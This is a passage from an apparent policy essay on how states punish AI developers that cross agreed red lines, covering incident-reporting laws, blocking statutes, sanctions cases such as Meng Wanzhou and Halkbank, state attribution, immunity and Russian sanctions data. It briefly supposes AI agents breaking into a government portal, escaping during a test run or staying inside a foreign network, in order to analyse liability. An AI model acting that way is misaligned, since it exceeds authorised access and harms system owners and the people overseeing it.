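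A Danish law that took effect in 2001 gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment if they reported their errors, with exceptions such as gross negligence, and penalised those who failed to report. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the law's first year. The Australian review similarly recommends that the government explore protections for developers that disclose AI incidents. It suggests modelling them on Australia's existing rules for cyber incidents, which restrict how agencies can use a company's information but do not give the company immunity. An engineer deciding whether to report that a red line has been crossed would probably want a clearer promise of protection.

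## How home states resist or bargain over punishment of their firms

A developer's home state can take up the developer's dispute, even though one reason to punish a developer rather than its country is to avoid a dispute with the government. Under a procedure in international law called diplomatic protection, the home state may bring a claim if another state wrongfully injures its company and the local courts give the company no remedy. Governments seldom wait for the courts, and instead lobby, threaten tariffs or, in the worst cases, arrest someone.

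This kind of resistance can defeat a threat even if the home state pays the developer nothing. In the invented example, if fear of retaliation lowers the chance of outside states acting from 0.8 to 0.3, the $200 million precaution no longer pays for itself.

### When a refusal to trade becomes intervention

States are generally free to choose whom they trade with. In the 1980s the United States stopped aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90% and then banned trade with it. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that these measures did not breach the general rule against intervention, which forbids coercing a state over matters it may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. But the court found that the embargo violated a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries, so a state may have given up some of its freedom to stop trading by treaty.

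By this reasoning, Australia could stop buying OpenAI's models and refuse visas to the company's executives without infringing American sovereignty. An asset freeze goes further because it takes control of property the company already owns, although private companies lack the immunity that protects much of a government's property. Australia would have a weaker case if it kept a freeze in place until Congress passed a particular AI law, because it would then be coercing the US government over its legislation. It could avoid that problem by demanding that OpenAI repair its test environments instead.

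China and many developing countries reject sanctions that the UN Security Council has not approved. The UN General Assembly regularly votes to condemn "unilateral coercive measures", despite opposition from the United States and EU members. China still imposes its own sanctions, as it did on the drone maker Skydio, and describes them as countermeasures.

Secondary sanctions divide even close allies. Few governments dispute that the United States may forbid an American bank to serve a developer. Governments disagree over whether the US Treasury may also tell a cloud company in Singapore to drop the developer or lose access to dollars, when no American is involved in the two companies' business. US officials argue that they are only deciding who may use the American financial system. The EU argues that the United States is breaking international law by regulating foreigners' conduct to which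 it has no real connection. The American argument is coherent on paper, but a bank that cannot survive without dollars has little choice but to comply.

The US objection to the ICC rests on consent. Marc Weller explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026) that a state traditionally answers only to international courts it has accepted. The United States, Israel and Russia extend this principle to their citizens. Weller replies that any state can try foreigners for crimes on its territory, and can try the gravest crimes wherever they happened, so states should be able to pool these powers in a shared court. The same argument would support an international court for AI crimes, but only for conduct that its members could already prosecute in their own courts.

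### Laws that forbid companies to obey

Some governments forbid companies to comply with another country's sanctions. The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996 against American laws on trade with Cuba, Iran and Libya, and updated it in 2018 after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran. It works as follows:

1. The European Commission adds a foreign law to the statute's annex. It can do so without a positive vote from national governments or the European Parliament, as Duval (2026), in *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump*, points out.
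2. European companies whose interests the foreign law affects must tell the Commission within 30 days.
3. They may not comply with the law unless the Commission gives them permission, which it can do if refusing to comply would seriously damage their interests or the EU's.
4. European courts may not enforce foreign judgments or official decisions that are based on the law.
5. Companies can sue to recover losses that the law has caused them, and national authorities can penalise companies that obey it.

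The statute cannot stop the United States from punishing a European company that defies American sanctions. After 2018, large companies such as the French oil group Total left Iran anyway. EU governments have applied the statute rarely and in different ways, according to Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025). Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights group under US sanctions, wants the EU to use the statute more.

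China's commerce ministry issued similar rules in January 2021. They apply when a foreign law wrongly stops Chinese companies from doing normal business with a third country. A company must report the problem within 30 days, and officials can then issue an order forbidding compliance with the foreign law. Companies can apply for an exemption, but if one complies with the law without an exemption, those it harms can sue it in a Chinese court. The government may support companies that lose money by following the order.

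The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which China passed that June, covers measures aimed at China itself and lets officials retaliate. They can refuse visas to people who helped design or carry out foreign sanctions, freeze their property in China and forbid Chinese companies to deal with them. Officials can also take these steps against their spouses and organisations they run. The law also forbids anyone to implement the foreign sanctions. If the United States froze Zhipu's assets and a European bank's Shanghai branch closed the company's account in response, Zhipu could sue the bank in China.

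### Withholding people, money and evidence

Many countries, including China, France and Germany, generally refuse to extradite their own citizens, although Germany makes exceptions for extradition to EU member states and international courts. The United States does extradite its citizens, so an American executive at OpenAI could not rely on citizenship alone to avoid extradition.

A state that refuses extradition can prosecute the suspect itself. Germany would not extradite Volkswagen's former chief executive to the United States, but in May 2025 a German court convicted four other former managers and engineers over the emissions fraud and sentenced two of them to prison. Germany's refusal protected its authority over its citizens more than it did the company.

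Courts are usually reluctant to collect foreign fines, even without a special law. Britain went further in 1980, after disputes over American competition law, by barring its courts from enforcing foreign awards of multiple damages, which exceed the loss they compensate. It also allowed British companies that had paid such damages to sue to recover the excess.

For AI, a home state's most important form of resistance could be a ban on sending evidence abroad. In 1976 Australia passed a law to keep its uranium producers' documents out of an American lawsuit over an alleged cartel. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. The government could therefore stop a Chinese developer from handing over test-run records to show that it had taken precautions. That developer could not then benefit from a reduced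 penalty for reporting its own crossing.

### A company caught between two laws

A company can face penalties whichever government it obeys when two governments give it conflicting orders. In June 1982 President Ronald Reagan extended American sanctions to foreign companies that were supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Dresser France, the French subsidiary of a Texas company, had a contract to supply compressors. The French government ordered it to deliver them, and it did. The United States then cut it off from American goods and technology. Britain, West Germany and Italy also told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions in November.

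When only one of the two governments makes a serious threat, companies usually obey that one. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under US sanctions. The contracts were worth about €2,000 a month, while the Deutsche Telekom group earned around half its revenue in the United States. The maximum German fine for breaking the EU statute was €500,000.

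Bank Melli sued, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the ban on complying with US sanctions applied even though no American official had ordered Telekom to comply. A company may end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it did so to obey US sanctions, it has to prove otherwise. The court also told German judges to weigh the losses Telekom might suffer and to consider whether it had asked the Commission for permission to comply.

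The Commission sometimes grants permission. Mondaq's *General Court of the EU Issues Blocking Statute Decision* describes a dispute over decisions that allowed the assets of a bank, MEB, to be frozen in line with US sanctions. MEB complained that the Commission had not given it the full decisions and reasoning, but the court held that EU rules did not require this. European law could similarly let a sanctioned AI developer's bank comply with US sanctions without the developer learning the full reasons.

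### The arrest of Meng Wanzhou

A third country can suffer badly for carrying out another state's request, as Canada did after its officers arrested Meng Wanzhou at Vancouver airport on 1 December 2018 as she changed planes. Meng was Huawei's chief financial officer and the daughter of its founder. American prosecutors wanted her for fraud, alleging that in 2013 she had misled the bank HSBC about Huawei's links to Skycom, a company that did business in Iran, and so exposed the bank to penalties for breaking US sanctions.

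China demanded Meng's release. On 10 December it detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig, a former diplomat who worked for the International Crisis Group, and Michael Spavor, who organised business and cultural trips to North Korea. It accused them of endangering national security. The next day a Canadian judge released Meng on bail of C$10 million, and she moved into one of her family's houses in Vancouver, wearing an ankle monitor. Kovrig and Spavor stayed in cells, at first without access to lawyers.

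President Donald Trump told Reuters that same day that he would intervene in Meng's case if it would help him reach a trade deal with China. The remark undermined Canada's position that hers was an ordinary extradition. In January 2019 a Chinese court retried Robert Schellenberg, a Canadian drug convict, and replaced his 15-year sentence with a death sentence. In March China blocked canola from two big Canadian exporters, saying it had found pests.

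Meng argued that her conduct would not have been a crime in Canada, which no longer had comparable sanctions on Iran. In May 2020 the judge, Heather Holmes, ruled that the alleged offence was fraud, which was also a crime in Canada. The next month, 19 prominent Canadians urged the government to end the extradition so that Kovrig and Spavor could come home. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau refused, saying that giving in would encourage China to detain more Canadians.

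In August 2021 a Chinese court sentenced Spavor to 11 years for spying. On 24 September Meng reached an agreement with the US Justice Department. She acknowledged in a statement of facts that she had made untrue statements to HSBC, but pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charges in December 2022 if she kept to the terms. She flew home that day. China released Kovrig and Spavor within hours, after more than 1,000 days in detention. China said it had released them for health reasons, and the White House denied a swap, but the timing strongly suggests a link.

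The case was about one executive's alleged lie, and it damaged relations between Canada and China for years. China put most of its pressure on Canada, which was easier to hurt than the United States. An outside state that issues a warrant for an AI executive often needs a third country to make the arrest, and Canada's experience since 2018 gives that country good reason to hesitate.

### US measures against courts, critics and regulators

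The United States has sanctioned International Criminal Court (ICC) officials to defend Americans and Israelis from prosecution. In February 2025 Trump authorised sanctions on ICC officials who pursue the United States or its allies. That June the State Department sanctioned four judges, two for allowing an investigation of possible crimes by US forces in Afghanistan and two for authorising arrest warrants against Israeli leaders, according to JURIST's *US State Department imposes sanctions on four ICC officials* (2025).

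By September 2026 the United States had sanctioned nine of the 18 judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC). They included the court's president, Tomoko Akane, whom the United States sanctioned in August while accusing the court of an "assault on state sovereignty", as DW reported. On 9 October it sanctioned the court itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC."

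US sanctions against the International Criminal Court take effect on 7 April 2027. Van den Berg (2026) reports in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* that they will punish companies and individuals that provide services to the court. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court warns in its *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) that European banks, insurers and technology firms are at risk, and calls on the EU to activate its blocking statute immediately.

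Spain's prime minister had asked for the same in May (Middle East Eye, *Spain's Sanchez asks EU to block US sanctions on ICC*). In November the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, still called the statute a last resort, and the Commission had set no date for using it (EconoTimes, *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating*, 2026). Duval thinks the statute could work better here than it did with Iran, because a caterer or an electricity supplier in The Hague has little to lose in the United States. That is plausible for caterers, but the court's banks and software suppliers are in much the same position as Telekom Deutschland.

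The ICC's members are trying to bargain with Washington over US sanctions. In early December they unanimously adopted a resolution to set up a contact group of up to 11 states for talks, according to van den Berg's *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026). The resolution contains none of the limits Washington wanted on investigations of politicians and commanders, although several diplomats had said privately that members could clarify the court's powers over sitting leaders of non-member states.

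In mid-2025 Francesca Albanese, the UN's special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, published a report accusing companies including Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir of supporting Israel's occupation and its war in Gaza. She had no power to punish anyone, but she called for prosecutors to investigate executives. The United States sanctioned her on 9 July 2025. Secretary of State Marco Rubio cited, among other reasons, her letters to American companies and her recommendation that the ICC prosecute them and their executives.

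A US judge suspended the sanctions on UN envoy Francesca Albanese in May 2026 (Common Dreams, *'Albanese Has Done Nothing More Than Speak!'*, 2026). In June an appeals court let them resume while her family's lawsuit continues (Israel National News, *US appeals court reinstates sanctions on anti-Israel UN envoy Francesca Albanese*, 2026). On 23 November another judge ruled that the government may not punish Americans for sharing evidence with the ICC or information with Albanese. Earlier rulings had protected only the people who sued (Hurowitz, *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory*, 2026). The November ruling protects Americans who want to help, but it does little for a European judge whose bank has closed her account.

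Regulators have faced similar treatment. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the EU's law on online platforms. Eleven days later the US trade representative threatened to restrict European service companies and named several, including the French AI developer Mistral. On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States for allegedly pressing American platforms to censor speech. They were Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the law, and four leaders of groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. One of the four, Imran Ahmed, lives in the United States, and a judge temporarily blocked the government from detaining him.

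In July 2025 the United States also sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes, the Brazilian judge who had suspended X the year before. It accused him of censorship and of persecuting former president Jair Bolsonaro, and raised tariffs on many Brazilian goods. Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro anyway that September. Washington lifted the sanctions on Moraes in December, after talks between the two countries' presidents. Brazil's experience suggests that a large country can withstand this kind of pressure, but that individual officials still suffer personally. An official who has to sign a penalty against an American AI company will be aware of that risk.

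### A blacklisting that Washington postponed

The punishing state may hold back before anyone retaliates. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the US export blacklist. Approval normally leads to a listing (Stan 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*), but Reuters reported in June 2026 that the Trump administration had not listed the companies because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing.

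A senior Commerce Department official had been trying since late 2025 to avoid blacklisting Chinese companies, according to a Reuters source quoted in *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026). The article also cites a researcher at an American think tank who found no additions to the blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. China controls minerals that American arms, car and chip manufacturers need, so it can threaten the whole US economy in defence of a single company.

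Beijing welcomed the reported US delay in blacklisting DeepSeek but made no concessions. Its foreign ministry repeated its objections to the blacklist, while experts quoted in the state-run Global Times article *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) called the news "a positive signal".

DeepSeek escaped the listing without having to change its behaviour. The officials could have told the company about the approval and offered to keep it suspended in return for better safeguards, much as they suspended ZTE's supply ban in 2017. Instead, the approval stayed secret until it leaked, and the delay became a favour to the Chinese government.

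The United States was bolder in October, when it sanctioned five Chinese organisations over Google's trade secrets and ordered civilian federal agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry treated the two measures as a single campaign. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), the ministry demanded that the United States withdraw its restrictions, and asked it to honour the understanding between the two presidents and use their new dialogue on AI, but named no specific retaliation.

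China had been harsher in July, before any sanctions, when the ministry called American threats over distillation "typical acts of AI hegemony", according to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). Zhisuan was a small start-up, so Beijing may have seen little reason to risk the dialogue for it. Designating Alibaba or DeepSeek would test Beijing's restraint much more.

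### When home states give way

Home states have sometimes accepted severe foreign penalties on major companies. Several of the cases below involved accidents, so they are better guides to an accidental crossing of a red line than Meng's case is.

| Case | Conduct | What the home state did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei's Meng Wanzhou, 2018 | Alleged fraud | China detained two Canadians and restricted trade |
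| BNP Paribas, 2014 | Deliberate breaches of US sanctions | France lobbied for a smaller fine, but the bank paid almost $9 billion |
| BP, 2010 | Accidental oil spill | Britain accepted that BP should pay, but asked for limits |
| Boeing, 2019 | Design failure behind two crashes | The United States defended the aircraft for three days, then grounded it |
| Union Carbide, 1984 | Accidental gas leak in Bhopal, India | The United States refused to extradite the former chief executive |

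French president François Hollande appealed to Barack Obama over BNP Paribas, but Obama said he could not interfere with prosecutors. The bank needed access to dollars, so it pleaded guilty. France had some power to retaliate but chose not to use it. Giving way may have been easier because the bank had broken the rules deliberately, and defending an offender that has confessed is embarrassing.

After the explosion on BP's Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and polluted the Gulf of Mexico, the company agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims. British prime minister David Cameron said BP should stop the leak, clean up and pay appropriate compensation, though he wanted the company to survive. The spill was an accident, so Cameron could accept that BP was responsible without defending or disowning any British policy.

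Boeing's case most closely resembles that of a dangerous AI model already on the market. Two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. After the second, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft within a day and the EU followed. American regulators insisted that it was safe, then grounded it on 13 March, citing new evidence. By then most of the world had acted, and Americans were flying in the same planes. A home government would have similar reasons to give way over an AI model that endangered its own citizens, especially if many countries had blocked it.

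In 2004 the United States rejected India's request to extradite Warren Anderson, who ran Union Carbide when the leak in Bhopal killed thousands of people. American officials said the request did not meet the terms of the extradition treaty. Home states accept compensation and repairs more easily when the harm was accidental, but personal punishment can be harder for them to accept, because they can say that their citizen meant no harm.

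These famous cases probably overstate how often governments fight the punishment of their firms, since quiet settlements attract little attention. They also predate the race to build advanced AI. Chesterman observes that most governments outside the EU have been wary of new AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage. A government with that fear is likely to resist a foreign penalty that slows its leading developer, even after an obvious accident. It has less reason to resist a demand for better monitoring or prompt disclosure, which the developer can meet without giving up its chips or executives.

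## Developers that the state owns or finances

When a government owns a developer or pays for most of its work, any foreign penalty on the developer puts the government's own money at stake, and government officials may have helped cause the developer to cross the red line. Punishing the developer can then amount to punishing the state. A court may still treat a state-owned company as legally separate from its government, even though the government ends up paying the fine.

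### When a company's act is the state's act

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) contain three main tests:

- Article 4 covers organs of the state, such as ministries, courts and armies. Whatever an organ does in its official capacity is an act of the state.
- Article 5 covers bodies that are not organs but have a legal power to exercise governmental authority. The state answers for them only when they use that power. If a railway company has police powers, its arrests are acts of the state but its ticket sales are not.
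- Article 8 covers people and companies that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The state must have directed or controlled the conduct in question, not just the company in general.

Ownership alone satisfies none of these tests. The commission treats a state-owned company as separate from the state, even if a special law created it. An accuser has to show that the company was using public powers, or that the government used its ownership to bring about the particular result. China's central government owns more than 51,000 enterprises (Baetens, 2021). If ownership were enough, China would be responsible under international law for everything those enterprises do.

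Financing a developer does not make a state responsible for the developer's conduct either. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels, but did not hold it responsible for their abuses. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. By that standard, a government is not responsible for what a developer's model does merely because it gives the developer cheap computing power.

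The rules are stricter when the developer is part of the state. Under Article 7, an organ's act is attributed to the state even if the organ disobeyed its instructions. State responsibility also generally doesn't require intent, unless the obligation in question does. If an army laboratory's agent had broken into the Medicare portal against orders, Australia could have attributed the break-in to the laboratory's government without proving anyone's mens rea. It would still have had to show that the break-in breached an international obligation.

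Contractors fall in between. A state that gives a company lawful instructions is not normally responsible if the company carries them out unlawfully. But if the state controls the operation, the commission asks whether the unauthorised act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. A government that ran an operation to probe an enemy's network with a developer's agent would struggle to deny responsibility if the agent broke into the wrong network, but could easily deny it if it had hired the agent only to summarise tax forms.

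A government can also become responsible for a crossing after it happens. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the occupation became an act of the Iranian state once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities endorsed it and decided to prolong it. The International Law Commission (2007) distinguishes this from merely supporting or approving of the conduct. A home state that compensates a punished developer therefore does not automatically accept responsibility for the crossing. Its position would be much closer to Iran's if it learned that the developer's agent was inside a foreign system and ordered the developer to leave the agent there.

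### From military laboratories to government contractors

| Developer | Connection with the state | Is an unchosen crossing the state's act? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Academy of Military Sciences, China | Part of the armed forces | Yes |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Non-profit institute founded with government backing | Only if it was using public powers or officials directed the conduct |
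| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Company created by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund | Normally no, but the prime minister chairs it |
| Sberbank, Russia | The state owns 50% plus one share | Normally no |
| Zhipu, China | Local state funds hold minority stakes | No, unless officials directed the conduct |
| OpenAI, United States | Large defence contract | No, unless officials directed the conduct |

The military academy is the clearest case. In 2024 some of its researchers helped write a paper on ChatBIT, a military chatbot built on a freely available model from the American company Meta. If a tool like that crossed a red line, a foreign state would have little reason to look for a company to punish.

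BAAI is harder to classify. The Beijing city government and China's science ministry backed its creation in 2018, but it describes itself as a private non-profit institution. The United States did not have to decide whether BAAI's conduct is attributable to the Chinese state before putting it on the Entity List in March 2025, because the test for a listing concerns risk to American interests.

Russia's National Wealth Fund holds the state's controlling stake in Sberbank, a bank that also develops the GigaChat models. Training a chatbot for customers is ordinary business, so an accident during training would normally be attributed to the bank rather than the state. Humain belongs to a fund that the Saudi government controls, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also the prime minister, became Humain's chairman when the company launched in May 2025. His position makes it easier to argue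 that the state directed a decision he took himself, though it does not make every decision at Humain an act of the state.

Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University, and its backers have included Alibaba, Tencent and state funds. In March 2025 it raised more than 1 billion yuan (about $137 million) from investors including a Hangzhou state fund, and another 500 million yuan from Huafa, a state-owned group in Zhuhai. State investors can influence a company without owning most of it. *State responsibility for acts of SOEs* (Bekker, 2023) quotes a UN definition of state-owned enterprises that includes companies in which a "significant minority" stake gives the government control. A company can meet that definition and still fail all three attribution tests.

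The House Homeland Security Committee's November 2026 report, which has an annex on state support for Chinese developers, describes these companies as far more dependent on the government. The chairmen's foreword says the leading ones sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing, and increasingly "answer to Beijing". The foreword also cites an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

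The chairmen want to build up American competitors and impose costs on the Chinese companies, so they have reason to present commercial investment as political control. Zhipu's accounts confirm large losses, but losses do not show who controls the company. A state can also have a general policy of promoting open models without directing the test run in which an agent escapes.

In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A contract can give officials control over the work they pay for, so a company's actions on a military project might count as the state's, even if its actions on a consumer product do not.

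### What immunity protects

States are generally immune from each other's courts, and their companies sometimes share that immunity. In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 covers a company if a foreign state directly owns most of its shares. Sberbank could probably claim this protection, but Zhipu could not. Selling to a government does not make a private company immune, and in 2021 an American appeals court let WhatsApp's lawsuit against the spyware maker NSO continue for that reason.

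The most important exception is for commercial activity. American judges look at the kind of act the state performed, not its purpose. A government that buys boots for its army is doing what any buyer does, so the bootmaker can sue if the government does not pay. Selling access to an AI model is also commercial. Breaking into a computer is harder to classify, because a court could see it as either a product test that went wrong or something like espionage.

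Australia has penalised a company owned by another state. Its competition regulator sued Garuda, Indonesia's national airline, for fixing the price of air freight. Indonesia owned about 95% of the airline. In 2012 Australia's highest court ruled that Garuda had no immunity because the case concerned commercial transactions, and in 2019 a court fined it A$19 million. A court could similarly fine a state-owned AI developer for crossing a red line if the crossing arose from its commercial business.

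The fullest test of criminal immunity involved Halkbank, a bank that the Turkish state controls. In 2019 American prosecutors charged it with helping Iran evade sanctions. Al-Monitor's *Turkey's Halkbank, US Justice Department deferred prosecution agreement, judge says* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Berman rejected the bank's claim to immunity in 2020, and that an appeals court agreed the next year because the alleged misconduct was commercial.

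In 2023 the US Supreme Court held that the 1976 statute does not apply to criminal cases, and told the appeals court to reconsider whether older, judge-made rules gave Halkbank immunity. The appeals court ruled in 2024 that they did not. On 6 October 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the bank's final appeal, according to Bloomberg's *Halkbank Rejected by US Supreme Court on Criminal Charges* (2025), and the bank's shares fell by as much as 10%.

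Halkbank had lost its claim to immunity but never faced a trial, because the Trump administration agreed in March 2026 to suspend the prosecution. The bank had to avoid transactions that benefit Iran and hire a monitor to review its compliance, but it paid nothing, according to Cyprus Mail's *Turkey's Halkbank settles US criminal case over Iran sanctions violations* (2026). At a hearing two days later, Berman asked prosecutors to explain the deal, citing objections from a group representing American victims of terrorism that the bank would pay nothing after allegedly helping Iran move $20 billion (Bloomberg's *US Deal With Halkbank Questioned by Judge, Terror Victim Group* (2026)).

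American judges have little power to reject such agreements, according to Middle East Online's *Halkbank cleared as US judge dismisses landmark Iran sanctions case*. Berman dismissed the charges on 17 June. Reuters' *Judge formally ends US prosecution of Turkey's Halkbank after Trump deal* (2026) reports that the monitor had found no violations and that the prosecutor cited Turkey's role in the ceasefire between Israel and Hamas. Prosecutors had asked for a dismissal "with prejudice", which bars them from bringing the same charges again, according to Willkie's *U.S. authorities dismiss fraud, money laundering, and sanctions charges against Halkbank* (2026).

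The case suggests that a state-owned developer's best protection may be its owner's diplomacy. After seven years of litigation, Turkey still had something the United States wanted. A private company's home state can bargain too, as China did over Meng Wanzhou, but a government that owns the defendant has a direct financial reason to do so. A developer that expects its government to succeed will assume a lower s, the chance that outside states act.

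Mehmet Hakan Atilla, a Halkbank executive, fared worse than the bank. An American jury convicted him in 2018, and he served most of a 32-month sentence. After he returned to Turkey in 2019, the government put him in charge of the Istanbul stock exchange.

### Executives who are also officials

International law gives a few officials, including heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers, complete immunity from foreign criminal courts while they hold office. In 2002 the International Court of Justice ruled that Belgium had violated this immunity by issuing an arrest warrant for the Congolese foreign minister, Abdoulaye Yerodia Ndombasi. The immunity covers even private acts and acts from before the person took office.

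Other officials have a narrower immunity that covers only their official acts but continues after they leave office. Former ministers also keep this protection. Courts and governments disagree about exceptions for the gravest crimes. In 1999 Britain's highest court held that Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former president, could face extradition for torture.

If Humain crossed a red line, foreign prosecutors could not charge its chairman, Mohammed bin Salman, while he was prime minister, though they could charge a manager who held no public office. Prince Mohammed has benefited from this kind of immunity before. The fiancée of Jamal Khashoggi, the journalist whom Saudi agents murdered in 2018, sued the prince in an American court. He became prime minister in September 2022, the US government told the court in November that he was immune, and the judge dismissed the case against him in December.

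Lower-ranking officials who run companies have less immunity. Yasir al-Rumayyan, who heads the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, claimed immunity when an American court ordered him to provide evidence in a dispute over professional golf. A judge rejected the claim in 2023 because the dispute arose from the fund's commercial activity. Herman Gref, Sberbank's chief executive, was Russia's economy minister until 2007, but that would not protect him from charges over how he runs the bank.

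Some American executives also hold public positions. In June 2025 the US Army made Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, a lieutenant colonel in its reserve. His immunity abroad would cover what he did as an army officer, but not his decisions about OpenAI's products.

In a 2008 case between Djibouti and France, the International Court of Justice said that a state which claims immunity for one of its organs, such as an official, takes responsibility for any wrongful act the organ committed. If a laboratory crossed a red line, its home government might therefore have to choose between protecting the laboratory's director and denying that the laboratory acted for the state. Other states could hold the government responsible in the first case and prosecute the director in the second.

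Governments can also sanction people who are immune from their courts. The United States and the EU froze President Vladimir Putin's assets in February 2022, while he was in office.

### What sanctions did to Russian companies

The best evidence on how governments shield punished companies comes from Russia. In *The Sword and the Shield*, Ahn and Ludema (2017) studied the American and European sanctions that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. Their data for 2012 to 2016 covered 545 companies that were on the sanctions lists or connected with people on them, and 2,392 of those companies' subsidiaries. They compared these with 77,995 other companies, mostly from the same countries and industries.

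The economists measured how much each sanctioned company changed after the sanctions, and subtracted the change at similar companies over the same period. This removes the effect of shocks that hit a whole industry, such as the fall in the price of oil. On average, sanctioned companies lost about a quarter of their revenue, half of their assets and a third of their staff relative to similar companies.

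The Russian government had published lists of companies it considered important to national security, the economy or the banking system. Ahn and Ludema combined these into a list of 374 "strategic" companies, 40 of which were under sanctions. The losses below are derived from their estimates and are relative to companies without sanctions.

| Measure | Other sanctioned companies | Strategic sanctioned companies |
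| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | −27% | −1% |
| Assets | −51% | −32% |
| Employees | −35% | −20% |

The strategic companies lost almost no revenue, which fits reports that the state was helping them. Bank Rossiya, for example, received the sole contract to service Russia's $36 billion wholesale electricity market about a month after the sanctions began. VTB, a state-owned bank, asked for $5.4 billion in new capital.

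The study found no apparent effect of state ownership after accounting for strategic importance. The estimate is very imprecise, so the effect could still be large. Still, the result suggests that a private laboratory on which a government relies may be as well protected as a state-owned one. By this reasoning, the US government might protect OpenAI more than the Russian government would protect a minor state institute.

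Ahn and Ludema's economic model explains why. If a government needs a company's product so badly that it would nationalise the company to keep production going, it can use that threat to take the company's profits in good times. But it must also cover the company's losses in bad times, because it cannot let production stop. The government therefore bears the losses that a sanction on the company causes. If the government can do without the company, the threat is not credible, and the company keeps its profits and bears its own losses.

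Other economists have reached quite different results. Nigmatulina (2023), in *Sanctions and Misallocation. How Sanctioned Firms Won and Russia Lost*, followed more than 600,000 Russian companies up to 2020. Sanctioned companies ended up with 38% more capital than if they had followed the trend of other companies. They received more government contracts and credit, and the state-owned ones also received more subsidies. In a version of the paper that covers 900,000 companies, Nigmatulina puts the gain for state-owned companies at 60%.

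Part of the disagreement is over which companies to count. Nigmatulina argues that Ahn and Ludema found losses because they included foreign companies owned by sanctioned Russians, whose assets other governments had frozen. Russia could not easily protect a business in Cyprus or London. Her comparison better fits a developer that works mainly in its own country.

Keerati, in *The Unintended Consequences of Financial Sanctions*, also finds that sanctioned companies did better than other Russian companies, shrinking by 29% less. Keerati attributes this mainly to large companies borrowing at home when they could no longer borrow abroad, since Russian banks preferred them to smaller customers. Nigmatulina doubts that market forces alone explain this, because the state dominates Russian banking. Either way, the sanctions mostly hurt companies that had done nothing to attract them.

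### What shielding does to the threat

In the deterrence inequality, r is the share of a developer's loss that its home state compensates. For the strategic Russian companies, r was close to 1 measured by revenue and a little over a third measured by assets. In the invented example with a 0.8 chance that outsiders act, the $200 million precaution stops being worthwhile once r exceeds one sixth, so even the lower Russian figure would be enough to defeat the threat. Nigmatulina's results suggest that some punished companies ended up better off, in which case the penalty would act as a reward.

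A state can quickly replace a developer's frozen funds, but it cannot buy advanced chips that nobody will sell. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) examines the much wider restrictions on exports to Russia after 2022. By the end of 2023, imports of the restricted products had fallen by 27% despite smuggling and rerouting through other countries. Output fell by 14% at companies that had relied on these products, and those companies also sold less to the government. Shielding should therefore weaken fines and asset freezes more than export blacklists, unless domestic chips are good enough to replace imported ones.

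The Russian government also had a particular reason to help, because its own policy had caused the sanctions. Officials might be less generous to a developer whose carelessness embarrassed them. No study measures how governments treat companies that foreign states punish for AI accidents.

Shielding moves the loss from the company to its home state. Ahn and Ludema estimate that replacing the strategic companies' lost revenue cost Russia at least $13 billion. In a later presentation, *The Sword and the Shield*, Ahn (2022) put the harm that shielding absorbed at $77 billion. The gap between the two figures shows how uncertain the cost is. Ahn quotes an analogy from the strategist Thomas Schelling, in which buying a bullet that an enemy can stop with a bulletproof vest is still a "splendid investment" if the vest is expensive enough.

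The invented example shows how this could lead to more care. Suppose the home state covers half of any loss. The precaution then saves the developer $120 million in expected penalties, so the developer will not spend $200 million on it. But the precaution also saves the government $120 million in expected compensation, and the government can order the developer to take it, since the developer pays most of the cost. The government is in effect the developer's insurer, which gives it a reason to inspect the developer.

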